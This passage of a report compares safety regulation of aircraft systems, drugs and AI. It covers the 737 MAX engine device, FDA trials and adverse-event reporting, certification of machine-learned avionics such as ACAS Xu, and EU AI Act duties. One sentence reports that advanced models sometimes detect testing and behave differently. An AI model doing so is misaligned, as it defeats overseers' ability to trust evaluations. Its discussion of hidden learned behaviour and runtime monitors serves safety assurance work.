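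CFM and Boeing knew about the device, and the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had jointly certified the engine in 2016. It is less clear whether anyone realized before 2023 that the device could fill a cockpit with smoke. Parts that each work as intended can still be dangerous in combination.

Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reports that in 2024 Boeing revised its checklists and added an explanation of the device to the operations manual. That November, the FAA decided that this guidance was sufficient until a planned software fix was ready. Some airlines and pilot groups agreed, while others wanted faster action because pilots might face smoke and a failed engine during takeoff or landing.

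On June 18, 2025, the NTSB reported that some 737 pilots it had talked to might not be fully aware of the two events despite the new manual pages. Its *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* urgently recommended that the FAA ensure airlines tell their crews about the danger and the revised instructions. Urging from some pilots had helped prompt the warning, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues 'Urgent Warning' On CFM LEAP-1B Turbofans*. The FAA agreed with the recommendations and said it had already alerted airlines, FlightGlobal reported.

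EASA followed in July with a bulletin, *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), but its recommendations are not mandatory. The NTSB had also asked regulators to check related engines on Airbus and Chinese airliners. EASA knew of no cases in service on the Airbus A320neo family.

Boeing and CFM expected the software fix to be ready in the first quarter of 2026. It closes the air valve automatically, and the FAA said it would require airlines to install the fix. On any MAX without it, pilots still have to shut off the air themselves, so their safety depends on whether they have learned the new instructions.

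### Whether fuller manuals would bury what matters

The FAA had certified all of these designs, and some of its staff knew about MCAS and probably about the door. Pilots still weren't told, so a duty to tell the certifier cannot replace a duty to tell operators. There is a serious case against fixing this by putting more in the manuals. An airliner has far more functions than a pilot can remember, and a pilot in an emergency may have only seconds to act. In the engine case, Boeing did update the manual, but some pilots still seemed unaware of the danger the following year. Endsley likewise criticized the FAA's 2018 order for its long list of possible symptoms, which did little to help pilots identify an MCAS failure.

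The argument is weaker as a defense of what Boeing did with MCAS. Two slides had been enough to introduce the system to Southwest. Boeing employees had also noted that new names in the manuals would raise costs, so the company had a financial interest in leaving MCAS out. The FAA official who could have refused to let Boeing delete MCAS from the manuals did not know the system had been redesigned. Prompt disclosure of design changes to the FAA therefore matters for pilots too, because FAA staff can't judge what belongs in a manual if their own information is out of date.

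Someone has to decide which features pilots are told about. The pilots' test, whether software can take control away from them, would have covered MCAS but not the door or the engine device. A broader test would be whether a crew might notice an automatic feature's effects in flight and misunderstand them. All three features meet this test, but applying it in advance requires someone to anticipate the misunderstanding.

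The right way to inform pilots also varies. A sentence in the manual may be enough for the door, since pilots mainly need to recognize what has happened. Smoke from an engine requires quick action by pilots who may barely be able to see their instruments, so they need to practice for it. In 2025 the FAA asked airlines to check whether their simulators responded correctly to an engine failure that would trigger the device.

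## Drug approval when nobody knows how the drug works

An engineer could have worked out what MCAS would do with a stuck sensor, because people had written its rules. A drug company chooses a molecule but often can't work out its effects in the same way, because they depend on human biology, which nobody designed and scientists only partly understand. Regulators still approve drugs, mainly on evidence of what the drugs did in people who took them.

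In the United States, the certifier is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the designer is the drug company. The doctors who prescribe a drug and the patients who take it are the closest to operators.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe.

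Reports of nerve damage appeared soon after the launch, and then reports of babies with severely shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 two doctors working independently, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, identified thalidomide as the cause. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children, and many others had probably died before birth. The drug harms the embryo only if taken between about the 20th and 36th days after fertilization, and many women who took it at other times had healthy babies, which made the connection harder to see. But the limb defects were so unusual that a cluster of them stood out.

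Nobody designed this property into the drug. People still dispute how much testing Grünenthal did, when it learned of the danger, and whether it could have done so sooner. Testing on mice, the usual laboratory animal, would have given little warning because mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or humans.

Thalidomide's mechanism stayed unknown for almost half a century. Some researchers blamed oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, and others thought the drug stopped blood vessels from growing in the limbs. As *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* explains, neither theory identified the molecule that thalidomide acts on. In 2010 a Japanese team found that it binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells select other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide makes cereblon select proteins that the cell would otherwise keep,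 and in 2018 researchers found that one of these is a protein embryos need to form limbs.

By then the FDA had approved thalidomide twice, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*. Doctors could prevent the known harm without knowing about cereblon, by making sure that patients were not pregnant. But this protection depends on the warning reaching everyone who takes the drug. In Brazil, leprosy patients shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and more children were born with the same injuries.

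### Trials before approval

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States in those years. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician reviewing thalidomide, kept asking for more data because she worried about nerve damage and possible effects in pregnancy. Her requests delayed approval until the news arrived from Europe.

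Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and it had to show in controlled studies that the drug worked. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this second requirement did not directly address what had gone wrong. But it made companies test their drugs on patients in fair comparisons, which also reveal harms.

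In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or something else, often a placebo (a dummy pill). If possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Because chance alone decides the groups, they should be similar in every other respect, so researchers can estimate an effect of the drug by subtraction:

effect = rate in the drug group − rate in the placebo group

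For example, in August 2025 the FDA approved Tonmya, a bedtime tablet for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. In three trials, 23% of the 735 patients on the drug reported numbness in the mouth, compared with 0.7% of the 739 on placebo, according to Tonix Pharmaceuticals' *Tonmya Patient Information* (2025). That difference is far too large to be chance, and we can tell this without knowing how the drug causes numbness.

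The FDA has generally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes, though faster routes to approval often allow fewer or shorter ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the company can list a use on the label of most drugs only if controlled studies support it. Tonmya's active ingredient, cyclobenzaprine, had been sold for muscle spasms since 1977, but Tonmya's maker still had to run new trials to add fibromyalgia as a use.

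Trials can easily miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that it strikes none of *n* patients in a trial is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 735 patients, a side effect that affects one person in 100 will almost certainly appear. The chance of seeing no cases is 48% for a side effect that affects one in 1,000, and 93% for one that affects one in 10,000. A single case may also look like a coincidence. A trial of any size will miss a harm that affects only people it excludes, such as pregnant women.

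To assess risks in pregnancy, companies therefore rely heavily on animal tests, and since thalidomide they have tested in several species. Cyclobenzaprine, the active ingredient in Tonmya, caused spinal defects in the offspring of rabbits at about a fifth of the exposure a patient gets from the maximum dose. No such defects appeared in the offspring of rats at about nine times the human exposure, or of mice at 17 times the human dose, adjusted for body size. Tests in rats and mice alone would have missed these defects. The company now advises women to avoid the drug from two weeks before conception through the first trimester.

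### Reports of adverse reactions

Once a drug is on sale, the company must tell the FDA about harm to patients. The current federal regulation, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event in someone who used the drug, "whether or not considered drug related".

The company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must also investigate the event promptly and report anything new within another 15 days. Serious events include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if it is not on the drug's current label, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. It also counts as unexpected if it is more severe than the label describes, such as the death of liver tissue when the label mentions only hepatitis. Most other events go into reports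 that the company files every quarter for three years and then every year.

The 15-day period thus normally starts when the company receives a report, whether or not anyone there believes the drug was responsible. The company can also deny that its report is an admission of fault, which removes one reason to delay. By contrast, the duty to report severe failures under the 2020 aviation law depends on the manufacturer's own view of the danger. The drug rule leaves room for judgment only when an event occurs in a study conducted after approval. The 15-day deadline then applies only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

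If a company fails to keep records or report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval. Doctors and patients generally have no legal duty to report anything, so many reactions never reach the company. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = *N* × *r* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of people taking the drug, *r* is the fraction who suffer the reaction, and *f* is the fraction of those cases that someone reports. Fifty reports from a million users could mean 50 cases, or 5,000 if people report only one in a hundred. The reporting system works best for unusual events like thalidomide's limb defects, where even a few cases are suspicious, and poorly when a drug causes more of something already common.

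The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known example. Many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, naproxen, but its maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon recorded serious heart and circulation problems in 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx after five years on the market.

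A company must warn doctors even without that degree of proof. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to add a warning to the label as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with a significant hazard.

### Studies that the FDA can order later

For most drugs already on sale, the FDA long had to rely on companies' promises to do further studies. After Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which lets the agency require a study to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected one if existing data suggest it could exist. The FDA can impose this duty to investigate only if it finds that reports and routine monitoring would not be enough.

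The FDA now routinely uses this power and similar ones. Of the 110 new drugs and biologics (drugs made from living sources) that it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one required study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

The 2007 law also lets the FDA order changes to a drug's label. Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (June 2026) reported such an order for Adzynma, which replaces an enzyme missing in people with a rare clotting disorder. Some patients had developed antibodies against the enzyme, with serious outcomes including death. Its manufacturer had to add a *boxed warning*, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

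### Stating that the mechanism is unknown

The FDA set the present format of drug labels in its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006; 21 CFR 201.57). In section 12.1 of the label, the company must summarize what is known about the drug's "established" mechanism of action in humans. If the mechanism is not known, the section "must contain a statement about the lack of information". A separate rule, still in the eCFR in June 2026, imposes the same duty for older drugs.

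Section 12.1 of Tonmya's label states that the way cyclobenzaprine treats fibromyalgia in adults "is unknown". It then lists four kinds of receptor (proteins through which cells receive chemical signals) that the drug blocked in laboratory tests. The company can thus report these findings without presenting them as an explanation of how the drug works. The FDA label for lithium, as revised in December 2018, also states that the drug's mechanism as a mood stabilizer "is unknown", although psychiatrists had been prescribing it for decades.

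The duty is easy to comply with, and drafting an equivalent for AI models would be simple. It does not require a company to look for the mechanism, so the same sentence can stay on a label indefinitely. The duty is useful mainly because it helps doctors judge how far they can safely extrapolate. A doctor who knows how a drug works can make an informed guess about kinds of patients the trials left out. Without that knowledge, doctors must rely more on direct evidence, and labels also have to mention gaps in that evidence. For example, none of the patients taking Tonmya in the three main trials was 65 or older. The company recommends half the usual maximum dose for that age group because another form of cyclobenzaprine reached higher levels in older people's blood.

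### What emerges after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted the safety problems that emerged after approval for all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that 32% of these products had at least one later safety event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals from the market.

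Most trials that support approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so some safety problems are likely to emerge after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

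Safety problems were more frequent among cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier and less certain evidence of benefit. Of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, 36 had a later safety action, half of them within about 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. That count includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team left out, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

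Each of these events is a harm that the approval process missed or underestimated and later monitoring caught. A higher count can therefore mean more dangerous drugs or closer attention, much as reports of design problems at nuclear plants rose with the hours inspectors spent there. No study can count harms that nobody has noticed yet. Still, only three of the 222 products left the market for safety reasons. For nearly all the others, regulators judged that doctors could keep using the drug with better instructions.

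### Why this works for drugs, and where AI models differ

The method depends on several features of drugs. The pharmacy sells the same molecule that was tested in the trial, and the company can't alter it without going back to the FDA. The label names a few uses and a maximum dose, so the trials can cover most of what doctors are supposed to do with the drug. Patients take it individually, and researchers can count them and compare them with people who did not take it. Harm usually builds up slowly enough for someone to notice a pattern and warn others, although for thalidomide this took about four years.

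An AI model's weights can stay as fixed as a molecule, but developers often replace them within months, and they can change the model's standing instructions or give it new tools at any time. Its uses are also much harder to list. Tonmya comes in one strength, and patients take one or two tablets a day. If a model recognizes 100,000 different tokens, the number of possible inputs 1,000 tokens long is

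100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Nearly all of the possible inputs to a general-purpose model are gibberish, and patients also vary in countless ways, so the number of possible inputs does not by itself decide whether testing can work. A sample can represent a huge population if testers draw it from the same population that will use the product. Drawing such a sample is harder for a general-purpose model because people find new uses for it after release, and some search for inputs that make it misbehave. If a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests, that rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail for someone who is trying to make it fail.

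Researchers have also found that advanced models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. Harm can spread faster, too, because a developer can release a model to millions of people in a day, and every copy has the same flaw. The person harmed may not be a user, as when someone uses a model to commit fraud.

In other ways, AI models are easier to study than drugs. A developer can run a million test conversations without endangering a patient, and can rerun one with a single word changed. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also count every conversation and search the records for failures, subject to privacy limits. Drug companies usually have to estimate *N* and *f*. But a developer that publishes its model's weights for others to run has no such records, and may know less about how people use its product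 than a drug company does.

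## Certifying machine-learned components in aircraft

Drug regulators rely on behavioral evidence because nobody designed the human body. Aviation regulators' methods instead assume that "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. An algorithm sets the behavior of a *machine-learned component* by fitting it to data, so the component's designer can't give that kind of explanation. Regulators in the United States and Europe are still working out what evidence to accept instead.

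### How ordinary flight software gets approved

Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard from RTCA, a US standards body. The FAA and EASA accept it as a way of meeting their rules, though it isn't a law. The amount of work depends on how severe a failure would be, which the system safety assessment determines. Software has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 26 if its failure would be minor.

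Under DO-178C, engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into detailed ones, and write code from those. At all but the lowest assurance levels, they must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Sometimes a detailed requirement has no parent, for example because a processor needs a particular startup sequence. The engineers then record why the requirement exists and pass it to the safety team. DO-178C therefore asks for a written design rationale mainly where no higher-level requirement explains the design.

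Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This is called *structural coverage analysis*, and it can reveal a function that no requirement calls for.

Suppose the requirement is to sound a horn when an airplane is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. The program has two lines:

1. If the altitude is below 1,000 feet and the gear is up, sound the horn.
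2. If the flight number is 9999, silence the horn.

An engineer wrote line 2 to silence the horn on a test bench that used that number, then forgot about it. The testers try high and low altitudes with the gear up and down, and the horn behaves correctly every time. But the tool reports that the instruction to silence the horn never ran. The team has to find out whether the testers missed a case, the requirements left out a function, or the code shouldn't be there. Here they delete the line. Without the coverage analysis, the software would have passed every test and gone into the airplane with the hidden feature still in it.

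This method depends on the requirements being right. MCAS did what its requirements specified, including acting on a single sensor, so tracing its code would not have revealed the danger.

### Why the method fails for a network's weights

A neural network could contain the same unwanted function without any separate line for a tool to flag. Let *a* be 1 when the airplane is low with its gear up and 0 otherwise, and let *n* be the flight number. Suppose training produced this formula, and the horn sounds when the score is above zero:

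score = 10*a* − 100 · max(0, *n* − 9998)

The last term is zero for every flight number up to 9998, and the horn works. For flight 9999, a low airplane with its gear up scores 10 − 100 = −90, and the horn stays silent. A test with any flight number runs the whole formula, so the coverage tool finds no unexecuted code.

A reader can spot the problem in a formula this short. In a real network, the same effect could be spread over thousands of weights that also contribute to ordinary decisions. A tool could record which units have never produced a value above zero, but individual units have no requirements to compare that record against.

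The FAA describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken" for learned systems. The most detailed requirements are, in effect, the trained network itself. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network to the list of weights, but they can't trace the weights to anything a person intended. The FAA also expects failure analysis to be difficult, because the anomalous behavior of such a system may not be "identified, or even identifiable". The 2020 Act requires an airliner designer to give the FAA a safety assessment, and a learned component would make part of it hard to write.

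### ACAS X, a table that people did not write

Regulators had already accepted one system, ACAS X, whose individual decisions no person wrote. It detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells an airliner's pilots to climb or descend. People wrote the decision rules for its predecessor, TCAS, and revised them over decades. For ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, had a computer calculate the decisions.

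The engineers wrote two things. One was a model of how an encounter is likely to develop, including how aircraft move and how pilots respond to advice. The other was a set of costs, with a very high one for a collision and small ones for disturbing the crew. A method called *dynamic programming* then worked backward from the moment of collision and gave each possible action *a* in each situation *s* a score:

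*Q*(*s*, *a*) = −cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The sum runs over the situations *s*′ that could come next, each weighted by its probability. Taking the maximum means assuming that the system will choose the best action *a*′ in each one. In flight, the equipment looks up the current situation and takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10 (both numbers are invented). An intruder is half a minute away and has a 1% chance of staying on a dangerous course. If it does, a later alert would leave only a 0.05% risk of collision. The average penalty for waiting is then 1% × (10 + 0.0005 × 10,000) = 0.15, while the penalty for alerting now is at least 10. The best action is therefore to wait, and the rule to hold off the alert comes from the calculation rather than from an engineer.

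The FAA's roadmap lists ACAS X as an early use of machine learning. The label fits loosely, since the system's decisions were computed from a model that people wrote, not learned from examples. This matters for design rationale because an engineer can find out why the table advises a climb in some situation by comparing the scores and recomputing them from the model and the costs. This gives a real reason for the advice, although it is only as good as the model. The reasons for the costs are weaker. Developers simulated huge numbers of encounters, adjusted the costs or the model where the advice was unsafe or annoying, and ran the calculation again. They chose some values because the results looked better.

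RTCA published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. It includes the algorithms and the tables, and the FAA accepts equipment that meets it. Developers supported the design with simulations, flight tests and comparisons with TCAS. An equipment manufacturer has to show that its equipment reproduces the standard's behavior, but it doesn't have to justify the table entries. It can use the ordinary DO-178C process to develop the code that reads the tables. The standard solved the tracing problem by turning the output of the calculation into a requirement. A neural network's weights could also be made requirements, but the tracing would then be a formality, because nobody could derive the reason for a weight as they can for a table entry.

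### Compressing the table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, and its tables were too big for existing aircraft computers, which had room for about 120 megabytes. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) started from a score table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes.

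They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Its inputs are seven numbers that describe an encounter, including the distance to the intruder, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advice. The network returns a score for each of five actions: no alert ("clear of conflict"), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Small errors in the network's score estimates can change its advice. If the two best actions score −10.0 and −10.4, and the network estimates −10.3 and −10.1, each estimate is off by only 0.3 but the order flips. A network trained with an ordinary measure of error matched the table's turn advice only 72–74% of the time. When Julian and his coauthors put a heavier penalty on errors that made the best action look worse or another action look better, agreement rose to 90–94%.

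The network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. In millions of simulated encounters, it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one operational measure. The researchers attributed the gain to the network's smoothness, since the table's output changes abruptly between neighboring entries. Although the network performed better on average, it was an imperfect copy, so a certifier would still have to ask about the cases where it differed from the table.

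### Proving properties of the networks

Other researchers tried to answer that with proofs. A later version of the design divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reached the same altitude. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes each network as having five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, for a total of about 600,000.

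The neurons apply the function max(0, *x*), which is a straight line on either side of zero. If one fixes which side each neuron is on, the whole network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

combinations, far too many to try. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that rules out most combinations without examining them one by one. They tested ten properties. For example, when an intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the drone, the network should never report "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input within the stated ranges.

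Reluplex did not verify every property. When the two aircraft are far apart in altitude and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either continue that turn or report no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. It ran out of time on another property.

The bigger weakness was that each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. A system could give defensible advice every second and still steer into a collision, for instance by alternating between left and right until there is no room to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analyzed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backward from collisions to see whether a flight could reach one. Where they could not rule out a collision, they made the cells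 smaller, until they found specific encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft collide.

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had a similar gap because it covered a single activation but not repeated ones. Bak and Tran's finding applies to early prototype networks, whereas the ACAS Xu standard that RTCA published in 2020 uses tables instead. The finding is still a reason not to treat a list of proved properties as proof of safety.

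A safety net can combine the benefits of both designs. The aircraft uses the network in most situations and keeps the table's answers only for those where engineers can't show that the network is acceptable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents such nets as a route to certifying neural networks. They work here because the table supplies a correct answer. Many learned components have no such table, because engineers used machine learning when they couldn't write down the answers.

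### Learning assurance

EASA's approach to machine-learned components is *learning assurance*. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed shifting assurance to the "correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and to the learning process and its verification. It saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on data it had not seen.

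The designer first specifies what the component is for and its *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it has to work. For a camera that finds runways, this might include distance, light, weather and types of runway markings. The designer then sets requirements for the data, collects and labels it, and sets some aside for testing. After training, the designer measures how well the model performs on the test data and how much small disturbances change its output. Engineers then convert the frozen model into software for the aircraft's computer and check that it produces the same outputs.

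That last stage resembles ordinary software development. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is about implementing a trained model on an aircraft without changing what it computes. Even a different way of rounding numbers can change this. DO-178C can still cover the code that does the arithmetic, while learning assurance covers how the model's parameters were produced.

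Statistics limit what the testing can establish. If a model makes no dangerous errors in *N* independent test cases, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below

3 / *N*

Thirty thousand test landings without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Such tests fall far short of showing that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the conditions the aircraft will meet.

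EASA suggests checking for gaps in the data by dividing the operational design domain into boxes and seeing whether each contains enough. Dividing each of *d* measurements into ten intervals gives 10^*d* boxes, which is 100,000 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for an image of 1,000 pixels. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls the evidence of completeness that EASA wants "a significant engineering hurdle" in such cases. Designers can describe an image by a few measurements, such as distance and brightness, instead of by its pixels, but the check then misses any condition that nobody thought to measure, such as a wet runway reflecting the sun.

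Researchers have also tried to derive the operating conditions from data where people find them hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) matches one such method, autoSAFE, to several of EASA's objectives, but cautions that this does not amount to compliance. If designers rely on a boundary computed this way, they lose one of the few parts of the file that would otherwise have been based on human reasoning.

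### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA hasn't adopted a full method of its own. In its roadmap, it proposes to gain experience with low-risk components before moving to more critical functions, and to write criteria for each project in issue papers. The agency also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose early any use of AI in a system or in preparing their documents. Applicants would already have this information, so the request is easy to meet, and early disclosure lets the agency get involved before the design is settled.

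To organize the evidence, the FAA has been studying the *overarching properties* with NASA and industry. These are three things that a designer would have to show about any system, by whatever method suits it:

- Intent: the specified behavior is what people actually need from the system.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

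MCAS failed on intent because its specification was wrong. The forgotten line in the gear-warning program would fail on innocuity. In ordinary software, engineers can use tracing and coverage analysis to find such a line, then judge whether it is harmless. In a neural network, they can't separate the required weights from the others, so they don't know what to examine. The FAA calls innocuity "the largest challenge for AI" and wants researchers to catalog the kinds of aberrant behavior seen in learned systems, so that designers know what to look for.

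Innocuity is useful because it expresses the purpose that coverage analysis served without prescribing a method. It also makes it harder for a designer to present a good average score as a complete argument. But naming the property doesn't provide a way to demonstrate it.

A designer can instead limit the harm from undiscovered behavior. In *runtime assurance*, a simpler backup program monitors the learned component and takes over if its output leaves a safe range. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. Often the reason will be that the backup is cruder. For example, a collision-avoidance backup might turn away from every nearby aircraft, which would be safe but would make normal flight impossible. Engineers also have to show that the monitor detects problems in time.

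### The proposals in late 2026

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, and EUROCAE, the European counterpart of RTCA, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. The committee is writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's W-shaped process, in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the actual hardware. The standard reuses much of DO-178C, and EASA is likely to recognize it as a way to comply with the agency's future rules.

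The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It appears to have missed that date. In August 2026, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) still cited the draft from the 2025 public consultation.

EASA's rulemaking is further along than the FAA's but also unfinished. Its November 2025 proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal is to apply them to particular areas of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

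| Proposal | Stage | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | Systems that assist people or cooperate with them |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Released for comment in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| FAA's roadmap | First version, July 2024, with no date for formal advisory circulars | Frozen systems first, starting with low-risk uses |
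| SAE and EUROCAE's standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Machine-learned systems, with a study of reinforcement learning planned for 2027 |

All of these would make evidence a condition of approval, regardless of what the designer knows. A designer who can't produce the evidence must either leave the component out or use it for a less critical function. This works only because an aircraft can't legally carry passengers without approval.

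### Whether data and tests replace the designer's reasons

For the inside of a machine-learned component, regulators are largely accepting evidence about data and behavior in place of design rationale. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of learned systems. It suggests that authorities ask how the designer chose and labeled the data and verified the model, but not why the model has the weights it has.

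People still have to justify what the component is for, which conditions it must handle, how much authority it gets and what happens when it fails. MCAS showed how much these decisions matter, and the proposals would put more of them on record. Engineers' reasons have not always been better evidence, however. Boeing's reasons for relying on pilots to correct an MCAS failure were wrong, and a proof like those for ACAS Xu establishes more about the cases it covers than any engineer's explanation could.

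The loss becomes apparent when someone changes the system. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the owner removed valves without considering their safety purpose, but it could have found out what that purpose was. An engineer who drops some photographs from a training set can't look up which behavior depended on them. The FAA's response is to require safety assurance for every new version, so that designers produce the behavioral evidence again after each change. This is expensive, and the FAA notes that it limits how often a designer can update a component.

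### Narrow and frozen

The methods so far suit small components that do not change in service. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once installed, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. It gives learning AI lower priority, and in 2024 it expected work on assuring the safety of such AI to remain in early research for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods might take three to five years even for the most critical learned systems.

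Early uses are likely to be narrow. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first uses in Europe to be runway-overrun alerts for airplanes, followed by detection of other traffic. The helicopter weight estimator is similarly narrow. In each case, an engineer can define a correct answer and check the output against it.

Freezing a model is easier to carry over to larger systems than keeping it narrow, but certification depends more on narrowness. The ACAS Xu proofs were possible because each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Learning assurance also needs operating conditions that a designer can describe, and these are hard to define for a general-purpose model.

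EASA has begun to widen its scope. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the June concept paper allows cautious use of ready-made models, including large language models, within strict limits on how critical their task can be, but places artificial general intelligence outside what can "presently be certified". One finalist in an aviation AI competition at EASA's September 2026 conference was a system that helps crews organize information and compare options in flight. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning and leaves the decision to the pilot. The system therefore has little formal authority, but a crew under pressure may still follow its suggestion, and EASA's conference paper warns that people can trust such outputs too much.

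## Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

Aviation regulators can keep a learned component out of an aircraft if its designer can't define its task precisely. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has to cover AI without a precisely defined task, including the large language models that EASA allows only in minor roles. The Act requires designers to document their reasons for design choices, even for AI whose behavior comes from training.

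### Two sets of rules

The Act has separate rules for *high-risk AI systems* and *general-purpose AI models*. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone tools in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and others are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. If a company builds a hiring tool on a language model, the high-risk rules apply to the tool and the general-purpose rules to the model.

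In the Act, the designer is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer". Many high-risk systems have no certifier, because the designers of most stand-alone systems assess compliance themselves. Others need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organization that a government has authorized to check products. General-purpose models need no approval before release.

### What the designer of a high-risk system must write down

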